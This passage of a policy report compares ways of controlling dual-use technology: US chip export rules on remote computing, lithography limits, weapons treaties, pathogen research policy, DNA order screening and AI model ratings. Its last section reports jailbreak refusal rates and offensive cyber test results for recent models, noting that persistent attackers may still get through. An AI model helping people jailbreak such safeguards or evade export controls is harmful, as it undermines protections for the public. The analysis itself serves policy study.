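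Even a chip's location can be hard to establish. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported in late November that thousands of B300s, a Blackwell model barred from China, had gone on sale after a new American rule. The reseller GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper that he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

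### The rule of November 2026

The new rule concerns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company in Shanghai can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there without importing anything. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS said in a 2009 opinion that such services were not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. An export meant sending goods, code or controlled technology abroad, and a customer renting computing power receives none of these.

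BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. It calls the chips "super intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order has replaced the term AI. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

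The rule restricts the supply of chips, not the renting of computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large volume of computing power to a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is the main target, but the embargoed countries also include Russia, Iran and Lebanon. BIS reviews applications case by case.

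A large volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 758 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which are about as fast as H200s for this work. A tenant with 758 H200s could repeat that training in about five months. The threshold is low compared with the clusters of more than 100,000 chips that the leading American companies train on, but it is still too high to affect university groups and most small firms.

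If the rule counted chips one building at a time, a customer could stay below the threshold by splitting a large order among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, explains that the threshold applies across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work among themselves as a single system. The firm advises operators to consider commenting on how this aggregation works. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold. The company could not easily train one large model on all 2,100 chips, but it could run three smaller projects or serve a finished model to customers.

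The rule also covers a data centre that takes on a Chinese tenant years after buying its chips. Export law counts a change of use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the goods. An operator that starts to supply computing power above the threshold therefore needs a licence for chips already in its racks. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. Suppliers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

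Data centres that already served such tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also took positions on whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, and Morrison Foerster considers those positions contestable.

One exemption depends only on use. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, need no licence however many chips they run on, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. This spares a large and mostly harmless business. But language models run on the same chips, and a data centre operator may not be able to tell which a tenant is running without inspecting its work, so a tenant that wants 5,000 chips for a language model has a reason to call it a recommender.

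The second half of the rule is based on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be sent on to China. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. BIS may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

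The lists of goods and the rules on end use can lead to quite different results for the same 1,000 chips. The cases below are invented, and all of them involve H200s and assume that no other restriction applies.

| Data centre | Tenant and purpose | Chips | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt, German-owned | German carmaker, any purpose | 1,000 | No |
| Frankfurt, German-owned | Chinese AI company, training | 500 | No, below the threshold |
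| Frankfurt, German-owned | Chinese AI company, training | 1,000 | Yes, because of the tenant |
| Frankfurt, German-owned | Chinese online shop, recommender | 1,000 | No, exempt use |
| Johor, Malaysian-owned | German carmaker, any purpose | 1,000 | Yes, because of the country |
| Johor, American-owned | German carmaker, any purpose | 1,000 | No, but the exporter reports |

In the third case, a Chinese drug company that wanted to study proteins would need a licence just as the AI company does. BIS cannot see a tenant's intentions, so it goes by where the tenant is headquartered. That is easier to check, though a Chinese owner can hide behind a shell company. BIS therefore expects suppliers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. If a chip maker sells to a server builder, which sells to a data centre, which rents to a reseller of computing time, the chip maker might have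 to trace the parent company of a customer four steps away.

The same rule removed an item-based control on AI models themselves. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091. The entry controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's SB 1047, regardless of their intended use. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and it never did. Export law can still apply to models without the entry, as the government had shown in June 2026 with an order against Anthropic over two of its models.

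### The case for controlling the machine

If officials cannot verify users and uses, they might do better to control what they can measure. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues this for the machines that make chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light, come only from the Dutch company ASML, and are barred from export to China. An older type uses deep ultraviolet light. The best of these, called immersion machines, pass the light through a layer of purified water to sharpen the image. ASML ships about 90% of immersion machines.

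Chinese manufacturers expose the same layer two, three or four times to get much finer patterns from immersion machines than a single exposure allows. SMIC, China's largest chip maker, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 although it had no extreme ultraviolet machines. The method is expensive, but buyers are willing to pay. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than that of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and that as few as 20% of its chips work.

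Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion lithography machines in 2024, 70% of the 129 that ASML shipped. Each could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, so together they could make 216 million. A 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 90 to 120 exposures, because it goes through more than 80 lithography steps and about a dozen of these need repeating. The 90 machines could therefore process about two million wafers a year if they did every layer, and more if older machines did the easy layers. Fedasiuk and Torres put the total at several million wafers a year.

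That is an upper limit, since it assumes the machines never stop, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. They report that Huawei, SMIC's main customer, wants 1.6 million AI chip dies in 2026. At only ten good dies per wafer, that takes 160,000 wafers, less than a tenth of two million.

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that American and allied rules let these machines through because the rules rely too much on the buyer's identity and declared purpose. A company that is not on the Entity List can buy a machine to make older chips and then use it to make advanced ones. Fedasiuk and Torres would instead set limits on technical properties such as the lens aperture, the wavelength and how precisely a machine aligns one layer with the next. BIS would presume denial of export licences for machines beyond those limits to any buyer in China, whether or not it is listed. Officials would no longer need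 to prove what a seller knew or a buyer intended. Fedasiuk and Torres would also stop ASML and other companies from servicing such machines already in China. These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months.

Much of this is persuasive. A lithography machine is enormous, has no off-the-shelf rivals and depends on its maker for years, so a limit on the machine is unusually hard to evade. Fedasiuk and Torres admit that buyers could import components separately and assemble them, but that is far harder than buying a complete machine. They also mention that SMIC has been testing a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre ones, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Press reports in 2025 described that machine as Chinese-made, and no limit on ASML's sales would have stopped it.

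The main drawback is that limiting these machines also blocks the ordinary chips they make for cars and household appliances. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, nearly $12 billion. Fedasiuk and Torres expect friction with the Netherlands and retaliation from China, but judge the alternative worse. They would not restrict less capable machines. If the limit began at immersion machines, it would cover about a third of the 374 deep ultraviolet machines that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024.

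The limits would also need regular revision, because an immersion machine's capabilities depend on its operators' skill. In 2018, few officials would have rated one as capable of making 7-nanometre chips.

BIS has instead tried to make its lists of users harder to evade. A listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and can set up a new one faster than officials can add it to the list. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to firms in which they own at least 50%. It suspended the rule for a year that November, after a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. The reasons for the suspension have little to do with how well the rule would work, and in the meantime listed companies can still buy through unlisted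 subsidiaries.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that it expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

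The draft covers a company that deploys a restricted model on computers overseas, but not foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A developer in Hangzhou could therefore serve users in Berlin from its own servers without permission, but would need permission to install the same model in a Berlin data centre. The two arrangements may be equally useful to a user in Berlin who wants help with a cyberattack. They differ in who holds the weights, and therefore in whether the developer can still see misuse and stop it.

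The United States made much the same distinction for computing power in 2009, when it controlled the shipment of chips but not their remote use, and it took 17 years to change it. China's list is not yet final. Until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

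## Chemical and biological controls: banned purposes and listed agents

American export rules start with a list and add rules about intended use to cover what the list misses. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons instead start with purpose, banning poisons and germs for hostile use but allowing them for peaceful use. The chemical treaty also has lists, but they mainly determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go.

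The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW in The Hague administers, took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This covers household bleach and, at a high enough dose, most medicines. Article II counts all such chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

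The permitted purposes for toxic chemicals include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The treaty also allows their use in law enforcement and any military use that doesn't depend on poisoning people, so an army may keep toxic rocket fuel.

Officials cannot observe a laboratory's intentions, but they can check whether the amount of an agent it holds fits its stated purpose. Medical researchers have tried ricin, a poison from castor beans, in experimental cancer drugs. A few milligrams in a hospital laboratory would fit that purpose, but several kilograms would not, even if the director said they were for cancer research.

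### Chlorine and the schedules

Chemical plants make tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year, much of it for plastics, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. The German army released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

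Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, chlorine is legal in a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules. A ban covering only the scheduled chemicals would therefore have allowed chlorine bombs, and adding chlorine to such a ban would have forced towns to find another way to clean their water.

Article II says that the schedules list chemicals "for the application of verification measures". They group chemicals roughly by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them:

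| Chemical | Civil use | Schedule | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarin | Almost none | 1 | Government approval to make it; at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals per country |
| Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 2 | Plants handling more than one tonne a year declare it |
| Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | 3 | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year declare it |
| Chlorine | Plastics and water treatment | None | No declaration |

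Chemicals listed on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are usually subject to checks, but listing does not imply wrongdoing. Article VI governs these checks, and NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, from India's treaty authority, describes it as dealing with activities that the treaty does not prohibit. Schedule 1 is the exception, because it comes close to banning the chemicals themselves. Members may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This strict rule disrupts little legitimate activity, since hardly anyone uses these chemicals for harmless purposes.

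Inspecting every chlorine plant and waterworks would take an enormous staff and find almost nothing, so the schedules narrow the inspectors' work. Using an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still illegal. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent. The attack broke the treaty even though no schedule listed the Novichoks at the time. Members added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, which made them subject to the rules on declarations and inspections. An export list with the same gap would have left them uncontrolled for those 20 months, unless a catch-all control applied.

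A ban on purposes requires agreement on what each purpose includes. The treaty lets police use tear gas on a riot but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid-based gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement. Not until December 2021 did a majority of the treaty's members decide that spraying such drugs, which act on the nervous system, does not count as law enforcement.

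A ban based on purpose can also cover too much. In Pennsylvania, Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car door and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn to her thumb. Revenge isn't a peaceful purpose, so prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014 because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

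The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has a general purpose criterion and no schedules. In Article I, members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This ban covers newly discovered or built viruses without an amendment.

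The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no binding system of declarations. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge weapons programme, partly in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Russia admitted this in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a protocol with declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Article I clearly banned the Soviet programme, but outsiders had no way to compare a stock of anthrax with the reason given for it. For chemicals, the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention help outsiders make that comparison.

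### Select Agents and the bird flu papers

American rules on dangerous germs rely much more on lists. In 1995 an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false credentials in his order. Congress responded with controls, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended them to cover possession. The Select Agent list now has roughly 60 viruses, bacteria and toxins, and any laboratory with one of them must register with the government and secure those it holds. Its staff also need clearance from the FBI.

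The list needs exceptions, because some listed agents have harmless forms and uses. Botulinum toxin is a Select Agent, but approved medicines that contain it, such as Botox, are exempt. The anthrax bacterium is on the list, but a weakened strain that vets use as a livestock vaccine isn't. The virus that causes Covid-19 isn't listed either, although it has killed millions of people. By 2020 it was spreading widely, so a stolen vial of it would provide much less uplift than a stolen vial of smallpox, and registering every laboratory that held it would have been a lot of work for little benefit.

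Select Agent rules control who may possess a listed agent, but not what a registered scientist may publish about it. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had results that alarmed many of their colleagues. Each had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread between people. The research might help health officials recognize which changes in wild viruses to watch for, but it might also help someone cause a pandemic.

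In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of the flu papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials would give the full papers to scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see them. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments in January 2012 and did not resume them for a year.

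The panel reversed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The new manuscripts made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The panel concluded that the papers would not immediately enable dangerous misuse, and it had seen new evidence that the details would help countries with outbreaks monitor the virus. By then officials had also failed to find a practical and lawful way to share the details with only some people.

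That last reason is important because the panel had first planned a form of screening. Without a way to check people, it had to choose between publishing everything, which nobody could undo, and withholding the details from everyone, including the health agencies that wanted them. Six of the 18 members still preferred to withhold part of Fouchier's paper. Nobody has publicly traced any harm to the two papers since, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because the feared harm was always unlikely and very large.

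The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the same manuscript to an American journal, and granted one in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### From listed agents to listed outcomes

In the week of the panel's second vote, the White House issued a policy on dual-use research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The U.S. government (2012) defined research of concern broadly, as work whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, farming or national security, among other things. But it required review only when a project involved one of 15 listed agents and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

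The policy's 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment gave 105 combinations, which a scientist could check in a minute. A vaccine study that left the anthrax bacterium unchanged escaped review, because the policy didn't treat all work with anthrax as dangerous. But the policy did not cover any of the seven kinds of experiment on agents outside the list, and the list included no coronaviruses.

Later rules tried to fill such gaps. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it created a review for pathogens that might start a pandemic, whether or not they were on a list. The review depended on officials recognising such projects and referring them. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the review panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Wolinetz (2024) told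 a Senate committee that policy seldom changes as fast as science, so oversight needs flexible instruments.

In May 2024 the White House merged these policies into one. The new policy extended the list from 15 agents to all Select Agents and other dangerous pathogens, and the kinds of experiment from seven to nine. A separate category covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen with more potential to cause a pandemic. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

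On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. Scientists quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health said the wording was so broad that it could stop studies with little risk and large benefits. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied laboratory safety staff's views of the 2024 policy, describe it as quickly rescinded.

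The U.S. government's replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It announces a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It drops the list of agents, keeps almost the same seven kinds of experiment as the 2012 policy, and replaces a duty to review such research with a ban on federal funding. The ban applies when research on any biological agent is meant to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system.

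The two policies treat the same project very differently, as these invented cases show:

| Project | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax vaccine study, bacterium unchanged | No review | Allowed |
| Making H5N1 spread more easily | Review | No federal funding |
| Making a new coronavirus spread more easily | No review | No federal funding |
| Study likely to produce drug-resistant tuberculosis | No review | Depends on the possible consequences |

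Unlike the "knowledge" test in export law, the new policy considers how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. It can also cover organisms that nobody has made yet, which a list of known diseases could not include. For example, it bans funding for creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which some scientists fear could threaten life on Earth.

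The treaties allow possession of anthrax for peaceful purposes. The federal funding policy, by contrast, depends on what researchers do and what might result, and hardly at all on why they do it. A scientist who hopes to prevent a pandemic still loses federal funding if the experiment has a substantial risk of a banned outcome. Under the policy, though, reviewers should weigh the benefits of work towards medicines and vaccines against the risks.

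Projects that could only potentially produce a banned outcome go to a new independent review body, and can be funded if that body is satisfied that they will not produce one. "Potentially" means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. Researchers must decide whether to send a project for review, and can lose federal life science funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report dangerous work. This test is close to what Kaplow calls a standard, and scientists may have to guess what it requires. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, nevertheless calls it "a single, clear standard".

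Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, is less sure. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him saying the policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases.

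The suspension has already stopped some work that looks fairly harmless. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 remain paused, and about half of them concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Studying how it becomes resistant to drugs can still come close to one of the seven outcomes. Some of the paused projects study antibodies and have no direct connection with a pathogen. Dropping the list of agents has therefore not ended over-inclusion. It may have increased it, because tuberculosis was not among the original 15.

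NIH, the main American funder of medical research, promises in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to process these projects once the review body and detailed guidance exist. The policy set a deadline of 17 November for that guidance, and in mid-November Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for it.

Other parts of the system still use lists. The Select Agent rules remain in force, and officials must publish a list of foreign institutions and people with whom federally funded scientists may not work. The new ban exempts purely computational research unless it involves one of these institutions or people. The policy binds only institutions that take federal money, although the White House wants further laws to cover private laboratories.

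### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order a gene by typing its sequence into a supplier's website, and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that these suppliers might provide the parts for a dangerous virus. Private groups then wrote screening software, which suppliers began to use voluntarily in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

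DNA suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are those that could contribute to disease or poisoning. If it finds a match, the supplier's staff investigate the customer. They might look for a real laboratory, relevant publications and a safety officer who knows about the project. The supplier should then fill an order from an established vaccine laboratory but refuse one from a stranger with no laboratory.

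Software screening and customer investigation work better together than either would alone. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a year, the software flags 200, and fully investigating a customer takes three hours. Investigating everyone would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 full-time jobs, while investigating only the flagged orders would take 600 hours. If the supplier refused all flagged orders without investigating, and two came from people with bad intentions, it would also turn away 198 legitimate scientists.

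The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) based the sequence check mainly on the Select Agent list. The department's revised guidance (2023) put more weight on purpose, under which people with no "legitimate, bona fide, and peaceful purpose" should not get material that could contribute to harm. This wording is close to that of the Biological Weapons Convention. The department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response says suppliers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern, including the final user if someone else placed the order, and keep records.

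Matching orders against listed organisms is quick, and two suppliers will usually get the same answer, but a match is a crude sign of danger. Most of the genes in a deadly bacterium keep it alive and have nothing to do with disease, and its harmless relatives often have nearly identical ones. An order for such a gene can trigger a false alarm. Software that looks only for listed organisms also misses toxin genes from unlisted ones.

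The alternative is to judge what a sequence does. A 2024 federal framework moved in this direction. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the framework's sequences of concern include some from unregulated organisms, and suppliers may exempt sequences that pose no known risk even if they come from regulated organisms. This should reduce both missed threats and false alarms, but biologists don't know what many genes do, and a gene that is harmless in one microbe may be dangerous in another. Proteins designed with AI have also exposed gaps in sequence matching, which strengthens the case for judging function.

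The framework also included a plan to lower the minimum length of DNA that suppliers check from 200 units to 50. A shorter stretch gives the screening software less information, and one that appears in a dangerous virus is more likely to appear in something harmless too. Stricter screening may therefore produce more false alarms unless the software or the human review of its results also improves.

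On 5 November 2026 the White House turned much of this from advice into a condition of federal funding. 王方 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers who check both the customer and the sequence. According to Harvard Medical School, the requirement starts on 13 July 2027 for DNA and on 11 October for machines. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that replacing voluntary screening with verified screening was real progress. He also doubted whether NIST, the standards agency that has to make the system work, would have enough money to do so in time.

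*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the system workable but recommends that Congress extend it to all buyers. The policy now covers the buyers the government already knows most about. A university laboratory with a federal grant has named staff, a safety committee and a project that reviewers have read. A private buyer may have none of these. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that suppliers will screen everyone once they have built a system for federal customers.

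Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says that one of the main difficulties in writing screening rules into law is keeping them adaptable. A statute that named particular sequences would go out of date like any other list. Hopkins suggests building on NIST benchmarks, so that suppliers would have to show how well their screening works.

### Accidents in well-meant work

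In the summer of 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, in north-west China, used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria, which cause a long and painful fever, across the neighbourhood. More than 10,000 people later tested positive. A check on customers would have approved the factory's owners, because they were making vaccines for farm animals, a purpose that the Biological Weapons Convention permits and any sensible supplier would accept.

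Careful vetting of staff does not prevent such accidents either. In 2014 workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the Select Agent programme, may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, believing it was dead. The agency also found that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample of a mild bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1.

The main objection to rules that judge intent is that they don't address accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that discussion of AI and biology has focused on deliberate attacks, although accidents persistently cause harm in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. Most accidents do less damage than a successful attack would, but they happen much more often. GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and people who work in poorly funded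 laboratories, who mean no harm but lack the training or equipment to work safely.

The risk of an accidental release grows with the number of laboratories, even if every scientist means well. Suppose 50 laboratories work with a dangerous virus, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing it in any year. The chance of at least one release in ten years is then about 39%. With 100 laboratories, it is about 63%. Vetting the scientists would not change these figures if they all meant well, but halving each laboratory's chance of a release would lower the 63% to about 39%.

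Safety also depends on where and how people do the work. The four biosafety levels for laboratories range from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms where staff wear suits with their own air supply. A good level 4 laboratory can handle Ebola with less danger to the public than a careless level 2 laboratory poses with a milder virus. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar argument against the July policy. Allen Segal, its strategy chief, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Better facilities reduce the chance of a release, but they don't stop people elsewhere from repeating a published method.

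American biosafety rules have relied on a rough label. The NIH guidelines, which date from the 1970s, apply to institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, so they can cover a harmless bacterium with an added gene and miss a natural strain of tuberculosis, which is far more dangerous to the person handling it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the rules to all biohazards and to reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

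The draft would also make accident reporting depend partly on the setting. Institutions would have to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, even if someone was only possibly exposed (NIH, 2026). At any level, they would have to report a possible laboratory infection or an escape that could endanger the community. The public comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet issued a final version.

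GovAI regards biosafety as a foundation for measures against deliberate attacks, not a replacement for them. Some precautions help prevent both accidents and attacks. For example, an inventory of dangerous samples makes theft harder and shows when a vial has gone missing by mistake. GovAI also wants a register of accidents and near misses in work that uses AI, and containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop until a person has reviewed it. Under its proposals, AI companies that restrict their most capable biology models to approved users would require applicants to have a biosafety certificate as well as a good reason for access. This would probably exclude hobbyists with home laboratories, even if their intentions were honest.

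## Rating AI models: computing power, capability levels and high-risk uses

A germ on the Select Agent list can do harm in only a few ways, and biologists know most of them. A general-purpose AI model can draft a contract, repair a website and explain how to grow a virus, so it is much harder to decide what a rating of the whole model should measure. Regulators and companies have tried rating models by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do in tests, and by the area in which people use them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on computing power and area of use, while OpenAI and Anthropic rate their models mainly by tests.

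### Computing power

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it predicts text well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

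*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy, sets the EU's threshold at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The legal test is capability, and computing power is a proxy for it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission estimates that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros, which puts it out of reach of hobbyists and almost all universities.

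The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it will be able to do. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, less than a tenth of Meta's total, yet V3 beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek ran. A threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore cover the Llama model but not V3.

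Such errors become more common as the field advances, because better training methods let developers build more capable models below a fixed threshold, and cheaper chips increase the number of ordinary models above it. A count of training operations also doesn't measure a model's reach, its scalability or its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The Commission accepts that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of any of these.

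### Capability levels

Testing a model measures its abilities more directly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI that improves AI. A model is rated High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them.

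A model rated Critical in computer security can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits without a person guiding each step, according to *How Good Is GPT-6 Astra for Cybersecurity*, an article by the security vendor MindFort. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, was the first model to reach that level. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to use serious flaws to run code of its choosing in real versions of the Chrome browser. It also found two flaws that nobody had documented.

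Outside testers got more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a success rate of 39% for Astra on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Astra is probably less capable than its ExploitBench score alone would suggest, but more capable than its Elite score alone would suggest. OpenAI has to judge what level such results add up to.

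OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, but with stronger safeguards. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so the restrictions already depend partly on the user even though the rating covers the whole model.

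Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types and a higher one for novel types. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold.

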